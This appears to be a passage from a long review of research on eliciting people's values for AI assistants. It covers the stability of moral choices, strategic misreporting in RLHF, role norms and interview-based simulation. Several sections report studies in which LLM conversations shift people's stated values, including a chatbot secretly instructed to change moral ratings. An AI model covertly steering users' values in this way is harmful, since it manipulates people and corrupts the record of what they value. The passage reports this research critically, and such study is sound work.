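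Unstable answers are a bigger problem for elicitation if people waver most on contested questions. Nearly everyone agrees that an assistant shouldn't email test results to strangers, so a developer can build that rule in without asking each user. Elicitation is useful mainly where people disagree with each other. If individuals' own answers also waver on those questions, the record of their values is reliable only on questions where developers don't need it.

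### The same patients, ten times

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested how consistently people decide who should get a kidney transplant. In each session, participants judged 60 pairs of invented patients, choosing which patient in each pair should receive the only available kidney. They could take part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs, three designed to be easy and three to be hard, appeared in every session, with the patients and their details reordered to make the pairs harder to recognise.

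In one hard pair, patient A would gain 25 years of life and supported two elderly relatives, while patient B would gain 20 years and supported one. But B had waited two years longer and would be able to work more hours. A got 63% of the choices.

A participant's stability is the share of her choices that went to the patient she picked more often. If she picked A 17 times out of 20, she scores 85%. Someone who made all 20 choices by coin toss would score about 59% on average, because one side usually comes up more often by chance.

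| | People analysed | Stability on easy pairs | Stability on hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study | 19 | 99.0–99.5% | 89.7–95.3% |
| Second study | 52 | 99.0–99.6% | 85.8–87.9% |

In the first study, only one of the "hard" pairs really divided people, and answers to it were the least stable. In the second, all three hard pairs divided people, and participants departed from their usual choice 12% to 14% of the time. Only five of the 52 participants gave the same answer every time to all six pairs.

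Haste doesn't seem to explain this. People took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, in one pair 13.7 seconds on average against 9.1. In the second study, they had to confirm each choice, and they went back in fewer than 2% of cases. Boerstler and colleagues also estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature and used the weights to score both patients by that person's own standards. On hard pairs, answers were less stable when the two scores were closer (stability and the gap between scores had a correlation of 0.43).

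So people do waver where the sceptics say they do, but less than the sceptics claim. Based on the averages and spreads in the second study, two answers to the same hard pair agreed an estimated 80% of the time when both came from one person, and an estimated 54% of the time when they came from different people. A person's earlier answer is therefore a much better guide to what she will say than a stranger's answer.

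The researchers also trained a separate model on each session and had these models judge every possible pair of patients. In the second study, two models of the same person from different sessions agreed on 80% of pairs, while models of different people agreed on 73%. This small gap probably understates how consistent people were across sessions, because each session model had learned from only 60 answers. The models of different people had learned from all of a participant's sessions, up to 600 answers, and so contained less random error. Even when a simulated participant applied one fixed rule without exception, models of its separate sessions agreed on only 89% of pairs.

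Some wavering is also compatible with a stable view. Boerstler and colleagues point out that a participant may be indifferent between two patients who score about the same, in which case choosing A one day and B the next isn't a change of mind. The Bradley-Terry formula already gives each patient about a 50% chance of being chosen in such cases. An assistant could record that its user has no strong view and decide on other grounds. The researchers add that the patients themselves would still care which of them is chosen.

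Close cases are also the ones that show where a person's view changes from one answer to the other. Methods that look for informative questions, including IRDA, therefore ask more about close cases as they narrow down what the person thinks. An efficient interviewer may then collect a larger share of answers that the person would change a week later.

All this evidence comes from Americans with no stake in the outcome. The researchers excluded more than a third of recruits for answering too few questions, and those who remained may have been more careful than most people.

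### The ceiling on accuracy

Suppose a person has a settled view on every question but departs from it at random 10% of the time. Her answers in two sessions agree if she follows her view both times or departs from it both times:

$$0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$$

Her test-retest agreement is therefore 82%. A model that always predicts her view will match 90% of her answers in any one session, and no model can reliably do better. A model that repeats her answers from the first session will match only 82% of those in the second. So a model can predict a person's answers better than her own earlier answers do, as happened with the ratings of photographs.

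The calculation also works in the other direction. If two sessions agree at a rate $a$, the ceiling for a perfect model is

$$\frac{1 + \sqrt{2a - 1}}{2}$$

This assumes that she is equally unreliable on every question, which the kidney data contradict. At the other extreme, she might always give the same answer to 64% of the questions and toss a coin on the other 36%. Two sessions would still agree 82% of the time, because half of the coin tosses would match, but a perfect model would also be right only 82% of the time. If her sessions agree 82% of the time, the highest accuracy a model could reach is therefore between 82% and 90%.

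People may be less consistent when they judge a model's answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants saw two answers to a query and chose the one they would rather receive. Ten of them returned after three days and judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons, which puts the ceiling on prediction accuracy between 68% and 80%. When the first preference was only slight, the two choices agreed in 17 of 29 cases, little better than chance.

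Ten people are too few for a precise figure, but if the true figure is near 68%, a model that predicts 75% of such choices may be close to the best possible. The researchers responded by testing their models only on strong preferences. This makes the test cleaner but leaves out the close cases that a personal model would also have to handle.

Repeating the questions raises the highest accuracy a model can reach. If the woman answers in three sessions and departs from her view 10% of the time, her majority answer reflects that view 97% of the time, so a model that always predicts her view would match her majority answer 97% of the time.

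### A changed view or a random error

A majority vote works only if the person's view stays the same. Suppose the woman is asked about her step count in five sessions and answers yes, yes, yes, no, no. She seems to have changed her mind, so the assistant should follow her latest answers. If she answers yes, no, yes, no, yes, she seems undecided. The stability score is 60% in both cases because it ignores the order. But a single switch can also happen by chance, since three yeses and two noes in random order produce one a fifth of the time.

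In *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), 404 people completed three to five sessions of kidney decisions. On average, they changed their answers to repeated pairs between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. The researchers also fitted a model to each person's choices in each session and measured how closely that person's models agreed. They split the participants at the median on both measures: 147 were relatively steady in both their answers and their models, 153 were less steady in both, and the rest were steady in only one.

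The steadiest group came to rely on fewer features of the patients as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues offer two explanations, and the choices fit both. Participants may have got tired and taken a shortcut, or they may have worked out what mattered to them. A model should ignore the change in the first case and follow it in the second.

They also report that the importance the least steady group gave to different features changed significantly over time. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because their measure adds up the differences between each session and the next. That total can only rise, and it would rise even for someone whose priorities never changed, because estimates based on 60 answers vary by chance.

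Prediction errors are more informative because noise and change affect a trained model differently. Steady random error reduces the model's accuracy equally the next day and two weeks later, but if a person's view changes, a model trained on her old answers gets worse over time.

Small neural networks trained on each person's own answers had an error rate 16 points higher for the unsteadiest group than for the steadiest. The researchers also trained networks on one session and tested them on later ones. For three of the four training sessions, errors in the unsteadiest group grew significantly as participants answered more questions after that session. Constant noise can't explain this growth. Some of these people may have changed their views, or they may have paid less attention in later sessions, which would also make their answers harder to predict.

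The two explanations call for opposite treatments. If the woman's view is settled and she departs from it 10% of the time, her majority answer over five sessions is right 99% of the time, while her last session alone is right only 90% of the time. If she changed her mind after the third session, her last answer is usually right, because the majority usually reflects her old view. Keswani and colleagues cite one method that tolerates random errors and another that gives recent choices more weight. A developer has to know which case applies, and Keswani and colleagues conclude that this is rarely clear from an individual's choices alone. They recommend collecting reasons as well.

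### How people reason about the cases

Several of the same researchers had already interviewed people about their reasons. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025), 20 Americans discussed which features of a patient should count, then thought aloud while choosing between the patients in each of three pairs. Two of the pairs came from the 2024 study, in which many participants had changed their answers to those pairs.

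Four of the 20 changed an opinion while explaining it. One first said that the hours a patient could work after the transplant shouldn't matter, but then used them as a sign of quality of life. When the interviewer asked for reasons, two others changed their view on whether dependants matter. In a list of choices, these changes would look like inconsistency, although each person had thought of something new.

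Other people were unsure, and some said they needed more information about the patients that might change their decision. If such a person imagines a missing detail differently from one week to the next, her answer may change even though her values haven't. A more detailed scenario would help, whereas repeating the same vague question would only produce more inconsistent answers.

Half of the participants used thresholds or similar rules for some features. One treated a patient with one child and a patient with two as equal, because losing a parent is terrible in either case. The same person ignored a two-year difference in waiting time as too small to matter. Another, struggling to decide between two patients, chose the one who would live longer.

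Rules like these fit badly into a formula that gives each feature a fixed weight. If a person follows such a rule and sees different pairs in each session, the best-fitting weights will vary even though her rule stays the same. So some of the apparent change in people's models may come from the kind of model the researchers chose.

### When the interviewer shifts the answer

In the studies so far, the questions stayed the same and nobody discussed them with participants, except in the interviews. Conversation adds another source of change. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, September 2026) tested whether a neutral-sounding conversation with a language model affects what people say they value.

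In the study, 200 American adults each read three real dilemmas from online advice forums. In one, someone had to choose between a better-paid job in another city and staying where their partner wanted to live. For each dilemma, participants wrote advice and then filled in part of a questionnaire based on Schwartz's theory of values. The questionnaire describes various people, and participants rate how much each person resembles them on a scale from 1 to 6.

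Three groups of 50 first discussed the second dilemma, and only that one, with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. A fourth group of 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. The models were instructed to act as a thinking partner, without recommending anything or arguing for any value.

After the conversation, participants gave personal interests more weight relative to social ones. The shift was 0.31 to 0.43 points (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations) larger than in the group that only read. It came mainly from self-enhancement, Schwartz's term for values such as achievement and power. By the end of the next dilemma, which took most people about six minutes and involved no AI, the differences from the reading group had shrunk to between −0.06 and 0.08 points.

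The effect may not have vanished as completely as these figures suggest. About a third of the narrowing came from the reading group, whose answers kept drifting towards personal interests. Judging by the reported significance levels, each difference also has a margin of error of around a quarter of a point, so a small lasting shift is possible.

It's unclear what caused the shift. The conversations took nearly four minutes longer than the reading, and the fixed summary only restated points already in the dilemma. People may have shifted because the models emphasised career and ambition, or because the conversations gave people longer to think. The sceptics would call only the first a distortion. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate the effect of the exchange from that of the extra time and engagement it required.

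Either way, this is a problem for value interviews, because systems such as GATE and IRDA record people's values during the conversation, when this sort of shift is likely to be strongest. Participants' advice also reused more words and ideas from their own conversation than from someone else's conversation with the same model about the same dilemma. A transcript or values card may likewise present the interviewer's phrasing as the person's own. Asking people what they thought of the interviewer doesn't show how far they shifted, because participants' ratings of the models didn't predict this.

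Other shifts last longer. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 people in Hong Kong rate how immoral acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a scale from 1 to 9. Participants then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings, and had neutral conversations about four others.

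When the chatbot argued for a stricter view, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and was 4.7 two weeks later. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.1 and then to 7.0. Average ratings hardly changed after neutral conversations. Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, so they probably didn't notice that one was trying to persuade them.

Because answers are unstable, the design has a weakness. The chatbot argued for leniency when someone's first rating was above 5 and for strictness when it was below. But an unusually high or low rating tends to be followed by a more moderate one even if nobody argues, because chance contributed to the first. The average rating stayed flat in the neutral conversations, but this doesn't rule out that explanation, since drops in high ratings and rises in low ones would cancel out. Teng and colleagues report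 further analyses that do rule it out. If the effect is as large as they estimate, a few minutes of argument can change a person's answers, and researchers who retest two weeks later would take the changed answers for the person's settled view.

### Interfaces that steer people towards a formula

An interface can affect people's answers even without conversation. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that little research has examined the effects of small changes to the screens people use to compare outputs. One group of researchers has deliberately changed such screens to make people's choices match the formula that a training algorithm assumes.

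Every such algorithm needs an assumption about how a person's goals produce her choices. In one task from *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025), people compare short clips of a car driving. The car loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching a goal.

Suppose the car starts five moves from the goal. In clip A, it drives three moves in the wrong direction, picks up two coins and has −1 point. In clip B, it drives three moves straight towards the goal and has −3 points. But it can still finish with 45 points after clip B, compared with at most 41 after clip A. Someone who judges the points so far will prefer A, and someone who judges the quality of the driving will prefer B. If the algorithm is built on the assumption that people judge the points so far, it will infer that a participant who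 picks B dislikes coins.

Researchers usually respond to such mistakes by looking for a formula that describes people better, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people follow the formula. They showed some participants the number it uses, trained others to apply it, and for a third group changed only the wording of the question. Showing the number and training people both brought choices close to whichever formula the researchers targeted. Rewording the question worked only for some formulas in some settings. When trained participants moved to a new task, they no longer followed one of the formulas, possibly because the exercise was tiring.

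The researchers say they change how people express their goals, not the goals themselves. That is plausible for the car, where the points are fixed, but nobody has set how many points the woman's privacy is worth. If a new question leads her to refuse the insurer, we can't tell from her refusal whether the question cleared up a misunderstanding or changed her view.

Training people to follow a formula would probably also raise their test-retest agreement, since a simple rule is easy to repeat. A developer could then have consistent answers and a well-fitting reward model, but little evidence that either reflects what people cared about before the training.

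### Telling reflection from influence

Defenders of reflective dialogue can reply that changing one's answer is often the point. On this view, a person who reconsiders because she has noticed something relevant now has a better answer, like the IRDA participants who revised their idea of respect. High test-retest agreement is therefore not the goal. Someone who always gives her first impression may show more agreement than someone who keeps thinking, so a developer who selected methods by agreement alone might discourage thought.

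The reply is right that stability alone doesn't make an answer good. But the reply doesn't show that any particular change came from reflection, and people can't always tell by introspection. Developers can check in several ways, though each has gaps.

A retest after a week or two, without the interviewer, would detect shifts as short-lived as the main one in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues. They recommend measuring values before the conversation, independently of it or after a delay. A retest wouldn't detect successful persuasion, which can last as long as a considered change of mind. It might also lead researchers to discard a well-reasoned change because the person has forgotten her reasons, so the retest should remind her of the considerations on both sides.

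A second interviewer can help detect persuasion. If the woman becomes more protective of her step count after talking to one interviewer and less so after talking to another, the interviewers are probably responsible. The view is more likely to be her own if she reaches it with both. Two language models may not be different enough for this test, because ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini moved people in nearly the same direction in the September experiment. Reaching the same view with two models could therefore reflect a bias they share. A human interviewer, or a model told to look for considerations the first one neglected, would be a better check. Having another group spend the same amount of time writing down their thoughts alone would show how much of the change comes from thinking rather than from the conversation.

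Whether she later endorses the new answer also matters, because the assistant is supposed to act for her. Simply saying "yes, that's my view" is weak evidence, since skilled persuasion could produce the same response. Her endorsement is stronger evidence if she has seen her earlier answer, the strongest argument against her new one and the instructions the interviewer was following. She could also be wrong to reject the new answer, for instance if she resents having been steered towards a conclusion she would have reached anyway.

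No study described here has run all of these checks on the same people. A personal assistant could use a simpler version for the few decisions that matter most. It would ask about the insurer once before any discussion and again two weeks after the discussion, and keep both answers with their dates and reasons. If the answers differed, it would show her both and ask which to follow. If she couldn't choose, it would withhold the step count, since she can share the data later but can't easily get it back.

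## Whether people's answers show their own values or what they want from the model

Someone who gives the same answer every time may still not be telling a developer what she values. If other people will use the model too, she can exaggerate her views to move its behavior closer to what she wants. She may also want a model to behave differently from how she does. The woman with the mail assistant might tell her manager that she has a dentist's appointment when she is going to the hospital, and still be appalled if her assistant copied her and told him the same lie.

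### Exaggerating to move an average

Suppose five colleagues share an assistant, and each rates from 0 to 10 how formal its emails should be. Their honest ratings are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and the assistant uses the average, which is 4. If the colleague who wants 6 reports 10 instead, the average rises to 4.8, which is closer to what she wants. The colleague who wants 2 can respond by reporting 0, which lowers the average to 4.4, but then neither of their recorded ratings shows what they actually want.

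If the assistant uses the median instead, her 10 changes nothing, because the middle rating is still 4. She could move it only by reporting less than 4, which would take it further from the 6 she wants. The colleague who wants 4 already has it. So nobody gains by lying, provided that each person prefers a result closer to their own rating. The drawback is that the median doesn't reflect how far away the other ratings are. It would still be 4 even if the last two colleagues really wanted 10.

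### What one dishonest rater can do

People can exaggerate their preferences in preference training even though they compare outputs instead of reporting numbers. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies a setting in which $k$ people each compare a fixed set of pairs of outputs. Each person's reward for an output is a weighted sum of its features, and honest answers follow the Bradley-Terry formula. A person misreports by answering as if they had different weights. The developer estimates everyone's weights and looks for the policy (the model's way of behaving) with the highest average reward. A training method is strategyproof if nobody can expect a better result from misreporting, whatever the others report.

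One of their examples has two people and two possible outputs. Suppose the outputs are email replies and the features are brevity and warmth. Reply A scores 0.5 on both. Reply B scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on warmth. The first person cares only about brevity and the second only about warmth.

| | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| First person's true reward | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Second person's true reward | 0.5 | 0 |
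| Total if both are honest | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| First person's reward if she pretends to hate warmth | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total if she pretends | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The first person makes the developer choose B by picking the colder reply in every comparison, which raises her true reward from 0.5 to 0.75. A method that maximises the reward of whoever is worst off has the same weakness. If the second person cared equally about brevity and warmth, that method would choose A when both people answered honestly. If the first person then pretended to hate warmth, she would appear to get nothing from A, so the method would switch to B.

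The damage can be much greater than this. Suppose ten people each gain 1 point from reply A and nothing from B, while an eleventh gains nothing from A and 0.01 from B. B also has a decorative footer that nobody cares about. The eleventh person always picks replies with footers. Under the formula, perfectly consistent choices indicate a strong preference, so the developer may estimate that B is worth 11 points to her. The developer then chooses B, and the total true reward falls from 10 to 0.01. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that one person can do almost unlimited damage of this kind to an existing method. Their proof covers the worst case and assumes the developer will accept one person's claimed weight even when it is as large as everyone else's combined.

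Ordinary RLHF is also vulnerable to strategic answers. Kleine Buening and colleagues cite research showing that it amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option points for every rival it beats. Under that rule, a voter can help her favourite by ranking its strongest rival last.

### The price of honesty

Making a method strategyproof can worsen its results. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any strategyproof method can do $k$ times worse than the best policy, even with unlimited data. Their proof treats training as a vote. Under the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from the 1970s, if a vote has three or more possible outcomes and no voter can gain by lying, the same voter always gets her favourite.

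Suppose that voter is one of ten people. Her favourite is worth 1 to her and nothing to the others, while another option is worth almost 1 to all ten. The method must choose her favourite, for a total value of 1 instead of almost 10. Restricting the choice to two fixed options also removes the reason to lie, but both may be options that nobody likes. Picking the winner by lottery doesn't improve the worst case.

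To get around this result, they assume that the developer can set every feature independently, so that the assistant can be as brief and as warm as anyone likes in any combination. Under that assumption, their "pessimistic median" algorithm is approximately strategyproof:

1. It estimates each person's weights from that person's comparisons.
2. It draws a margin of error around each estimate.
3. For every set of weights within those margins, it takes the median weight on each feature.
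4. It scores each policy by the least favourable of these medians, and picks the policy with the best score.

With perfect estimates, the best policy has as much warmth as possible if the median weight on warmth is positive, and as little as possible if it is negative. Someone who likes warmth therefore can't do better than count as one person on the positive side, and claiming to adore it adds nothing. With real data, estimation errors can push a median across zero, which leaves some room for manipulation. Leaving out a logarithmic term, the most that a person can gain by misreporting is about

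$$C\,\kappa\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where $C$ is a constant, $d$ is the number of features and $n$ is the number of comparisons per person. The factor $\kappa$ is large if her comparisons reveal little about some of the ways the model might behave. Four times as many comparisons halve the possible gain.

The assumption that features are independent is strong, because a short email has less room for warmth, and an assistant can't both tell the manager about the hospital and keep it from him. The algorithm also approaches the best policy only if the median weight is close to the average, which may not be true when opinions are lopsided. If six in ten people slightly dislike warmth (a weight of −0.1) and the other four love it (a weight of 1), the average weight is 0.34 but the median is −0.1. The assistant would then write cold emails however many people took part. Larger groups also require more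 comparisons from each person. One part of the error bound grows with the number of people, and if the group doubles, each person has to make four times as many comparisons to cancel that growth.

### A model with one user

If the assistant serves only the woman, she has no reason to exaggerate. Her rating isn't averaged with anyone else's, so if she wants a formality of 6 and reports 10, she gets emails that are too stiff. This is a good argument for keeping personal records separate from the data that trains a shared model, and for telling people which of the two they are contributing to. GPT-4 made this distinction unclear in the interview about abortion described earlier.

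A personal assistant doesn't always remove the incentive to misreport, though. If five colleagues' assistants agree on a meeting time by averaging their users' preferences, each user gains by exaggerating. A user might also distort her answers if she thought her employer or insurer could read them.

It is unknown how often people misstate their values to influence a model, since Kleine Buening and colleagues offer proofs and no experiments. To gain from lying, people need some idea of what others will say. A paid rater who will never use the model has little reason to try, but someone who wants a popular chatbot to favour her politics has more. Some researchers propose payments that make honesty the best choice, but Kleine Buening and colleagues consider this often impractical.

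### What people expect of a model that acts for someone

A person's honest answer about her own values may still be the wrong thing for a model to copy if people hold models to different standards. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, tested whether people do so, using two of the games described earlier. In their first experiment, 1,153 people in Britain rated how socially appropriate it would be for a dictator to give away each whole-pound amount from £0 to £10. Half of them read that a person made the decision, and the rest read that the person had delegated it to a language model.

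Participants could earn a 50p bonus if their rating matched the most common one in their group. This gave them a reason to report what they thought others found appropriate and to leave out any unusual views of their own, so the experiment measures perceived norms rather than personal values.

Both groups considered an equal split the most appropriate, but they rated most of the possible gifts lower when a language model made the decision. The ratings run from −1 to 1, and neighbouring answers are 0.67 apart.

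| Given to the other player | Change in average rating when a language model decided |
|---|---|
| £0 | −0.10 |
| £2 | −0.17 |
| £4 | −0.21 |
| £5 | −0.20 |
| £6 | −0.12 |
| £8 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| £10 | +0.07 (not significant) |

Niszczota and Antoniou conclude that people expect a model to be less selfish on its user's behalf than they expect a person to be. The ratings did fall further for stingy gifts than for generous ones, but the rating for an equal split, which is not selfish, fell almost as much as any other. I would expect this pattern if many participants simply disliked handing such a decision to a machine, whatever it decided. The differences are also small, less than a third of a step on the scale.

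In their second experiment, 1,505 people in the United States rated how appropriate it would be to reject each offer in an ultimatum game. They thought it about as acceptable for a language model to reject an offer on someone's behalf as for the person to do it. They found it no more appropriate to reject a stingy offer from a model than one from a person. But when the offer was more than half the money, they rated rejection 0.12 to 0.17 points more appropriate if the offer came from a model.

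Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that people don't want a model to give away too much of its user's money. That makes sense as a rule for assistants, but rejecting a generous offer is an odd way to enforce it, because if a model offers 8 out of 10 and the other player refuses, the user loses the remaining 2 as well. Participants may instead have suspected that such a generous offer was a mistake.

What people do can also differ from what they call appropriate. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) compared how people played five games with human and AI partners, including models to which a person had delegated the choice. In all five, people made decisions that lowered payoffs more when the partner was an AI. According to Niszczota and Antoniou, participants in that study also held out for larger offers when a model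 was the proposer, although their own participants didn't consider this more appropriate. Niszczota and Antoniou also mention another experiment in which players were less likely to reject generous offers from an AI, the reverse of what the norm ratings would suggest.

The main gap in this evidence for the woman's case is that the participants judged someone else's model, much as visitors to the Moral Machine judged someone else's car. She might agree that models in general should be generous and still want hers to bargain hard over the price of her flights.

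### Following the role or following the user

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that a model's role sets the standard it should meet, as it does for a nurse or a solicitor. A general assistant should therefore live up to the ideal of a good assistant, and to do this well it needs to know its user's preferences rather than copy them.

On this view, raters who choose the more helpful or less harmful of two replies are usually judging how good each one is as a reply of that kind, rather than saying what they would like for themselves, let alone what they would have written. A rater who writes curt emails can still recognise a courteous one and pick it. If this view is right, standard training already teaches models the norms of a role, even though developers describe it as learning people's preferences.

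Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that an ideal assistant wouldn't assume that a preference shown in one context holds in another. When options are hard to compare, it would help the user understand them and leave the decision to her. It would put her lasting values ahead of a passing request that conflicts with them, and let those values change without steering them. It would also respect other people, so it might try to talk an angry user out of revenge, and might refuse to help her harm someone directly.

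Their reason is that preferences are often unclear guides to what an assistant should do. The woman may want one thing today and another next year, or one thing at work and another at home, and her preferences don't determine which the assistant should serve. They accept that matching preferences works well enough for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade cost against quality.

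The opposing view is that an assistant aligned with one person should satisfy that person's preferences as far as it can. This view can accommodate a person who wants her assistant to be more honest than she is, because that is also one of her preferences. The developer just has to ask her how the assistant should behave instead of inferring it from her own behavior. Supporters can add that somebody has to define a "good assistant", and if the developer does, that gives the developer a respectable reason to overrule her. Where an assistant might hurt other people, the law could set the limits, as it does for human employees.

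I think the reply succeeds for matters that affect only the user. If she wants a blunt assistant, or one that never questions her spending, it is hard to see whose standard should outweigh hers. The reply works less well for the lie about the dentist. Even if she wants the assistant to tell it, the manager and everyone else who receives the assistant's emails have a stake in whether they can believe them. Her preferences can't settle that question for them, and the law rarely covers small lies.

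Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected to negotiate such norms, and would let users run separate systems when those systems impose little on anyone else. But people negotiating shared norms have the same reason to exaggerate as the five colleagues had. Norms are at least fewer and easier to discuss than thousands of comparisons, so an exaggerated claim may be easier to challenge.

The questions people answer depend on the elicitation method. In IRDA, people judge the conduct of the agent they are training, so their answers are already about the model. The privacy game recorded the players' own conduct, so an assistant that copied it would copy their lapses too. In Moral Graph Elicitation, people answer questions about choices in their own lives, and their answers become advice for ChatGPT. Participants may not notice that they are approving this step. A developer could ask the woman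 both what she would tell her manager and what the assistant should tell him. If her answers differ, the second should guide the assistant, within the limits of its role.

### Choosing a rule without knowing who benefits

When people have to agree on a rule for a shared assistant, hiding which version of the rule favours them is one way to keep them from choosing out of self-interest. The philosopher John Rawls used the same idea in the veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles for a society without knowing their place in it. Rawls predicted that they would give priority to the worst off, while the economist John Harsanyi predicted that they would maximise the overall return.

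*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) tested the veil of ignorance on rules for an AI assistant. Across five online studies, 2,508 people played a game in groups of four, harvesting trees from fields that held different numbers of them, for a bonus that depended on the harvest. In most of the studies, participants believed that the other three players were human, although they were bots. Each participant chose one of two principles for the assistant, either to help the players in the poorest fields or to collect as many trees as possible by helping those in the richest. Some participants knew their own field when they chose, and the others learned it only afterwards.

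In the first study, the odds of choosing to help the worst off were 9.3 times as high behind the veil, though with only 209 people in the analysis, the true figure could be anywhere from 2.7 to 37.6. In the second study, which had 776 people, the odds were 2.6 times as high. The result was similar when people steered a figure around the fields in real time instead of reading about the harvest.

Weidinger and colleagues also tested whether people stood by their choice. After the harvest, they randomly assigned each participant a new field and asked which principle they would choose for another round. The table covers people in the second study whose original choice would disadvantage them in the new field.

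| Original choice | Chose it again, after the veil | Chose it again, having known their field |
|---|---|---|
| Help the worst off | 66% | 30% |
| Collect as many trees as possible | 29% | 33% |

Weidinger and colleagues take the 66% as evidence that the veil leads to choices people endorse on reflection. But the two groups in the top row differ in more than the veil. Someone who knew that her field was poor had a selfish reason to choose help for the worst off, and that reason would no longer apply if she moved to a rich field. Suppose half of all people favour the worst off on principle and the other half follow their own interest. Everyone who knows that their field is poor then chooses help for the worst off, but only half choose it again after moving. If the selfish half choose at random behind the veil, two-thirds of those who choose this principle believe in it and choose it again.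 The veil would seem to make choices more stable without changing anyone's mind. The extra round was also hypothetical, so participants gave up nothing by standing by a principle.

People behind the veil mentioned fairness more often when explaining their choices. In the first study, whether they mentioned it accounted for 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, compared with 6.5% for attitude to risk. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that concern for fairness drives the choice. However, participants gave their reasons after choosing, and "it was fairer" is the obvious reason to give for helping the worst off, whatever led to the choice.

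Two variations make the results harder to interpret. In one, participants knew that the other players were bots, yet the veil still made them more likely to help the worst off. No other person could benefit, so they may have been protecting themselves in case they were given a poor field, or they may have had a view on how an assistant ought to behave whoever the other players are. In the other, the researchers replaced the descriptions with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B" and left only charts of the outcomes. The veil then had no significant effect on the choice. Weidinger and colleagues think that people need words to reason about morality. The phrase "most disadvantaged" in the original description may also have suggested the answer, much as the wording of a question can shape a constructed preference.

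The veil seems better suited to setting the norms of a role than to recording one person's values. Behind it, everyone has the same chance of ending up in each position, so nobody can favour herself by misreporting. But it achieves this by hiding facts about each person's position that a personal assistant needs. It is also hard to use outside an experiment. Weidinger and colleagues could hide people's fields because they had only just assigned them, but the woman already knows that she is the patient and not the insurer.

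## How well elicited values predict a person's later decisions

A record of a person's values is useful only if it helps a model predict that person's decisions. The most direct test is to measure the model's accuracy on decisions it hasn't seen and compare it with the accuracy a model achieves from information that is easier to collect, such as the person's age and politics.

### A two-hour interview with 1,052 people

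Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) ran the largest test of this kind, first published as *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. The paper, now titled *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, adds results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to the earlier ones for GPT-4o.

An AI interviewer talked to American adults by voice for about two hours each. It asked about their life story, family, health, money, policing and politics, following a script from an existing research project and adding its own follow-up questions. Participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire on political, religious and social attitudes, and a personality questionnaire. They also played five economic games for a bonus of up to $10. Two weeks later, 1,052 of them repeated everything except the interview.

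Opus 5.5 predicted each person's answers from one of five records:

- demographic facts (age, gender, race, ideology and party)
- a short self-description that the person had written
- the interview transcript
- the person's answers to other survey questions
- the transcript and the survey answers together

The survey answers given to the model never included the one it had to predict. The researchers also dropped 27 survey questions that the interview had asked in much the same words. Keeping them would have raised the transcript's score by three points, largely because the transcript already contained the answers.

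The original headline measure was normalised accuracy:

$$\text{normalised accuracy} = \frac{\text{share of the person's answers that the model predicts}}{\text{share of answers that the person repeats two weeks later}}$$

If a model correctly predicts 68 of a person's 100 answers and the person repeats 80 of them when asked again, the normalised accuracy is 68/80, or 0.85. The researchers calculate this for each person and average the results. The current version of the paper reports raw accuracy in the main text and normalised accuracy only in a supplement.

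| Basis for the prediction | Survey accuracy | Normalised accuracy | Personality error (1–5 scale) | Games error (0–1 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | – | 0.95 | 0.39 |
| Most common answer, or the average | 59.3% | – | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Self-description | 59.7% | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.27 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.28 |
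| Survey answers | 69.3% | 0.88 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 1 | 0.30 | 0.21 |

The interview improved predictions of survey answers by nine to ten percentage points over the two less detailed records. It also improved predictions of personality, but not of play in the games (in the last two columns, lower numbers are better).

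Giving everyone the most common answer would score a normalised accuracy of about 0.75, and a score of 1 would match the person's own consistency. The model's score of 0.88 with the interview is about halfway between the two, and the interview and survey answers together take it two-thirds of the way. This is much better than in the test by Jiang and colleagues, where GPT-4o did worse than giving everyone the most common answer, although the two tests used different surveys. A score above 1 is possible, because a model that captures someone's settled view can predict her answers better than she repeats them.

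Averaging ratios can also overstate a model's accuracy. Suppose a model scores 0.8 for a person whose own consistency is 1, and 0.6 for a person whose consistency is 0.5. The ratios are 0.8 and 1.2, so their average is 1, although the model's average score of 0.7 is below the people's average consistency of 0.75. Something like this probably happened with personality, where the combined record reached a normalised score of 1.00 although the underlying correlation was 0.86 for the model and 0.95 for the people themselves.

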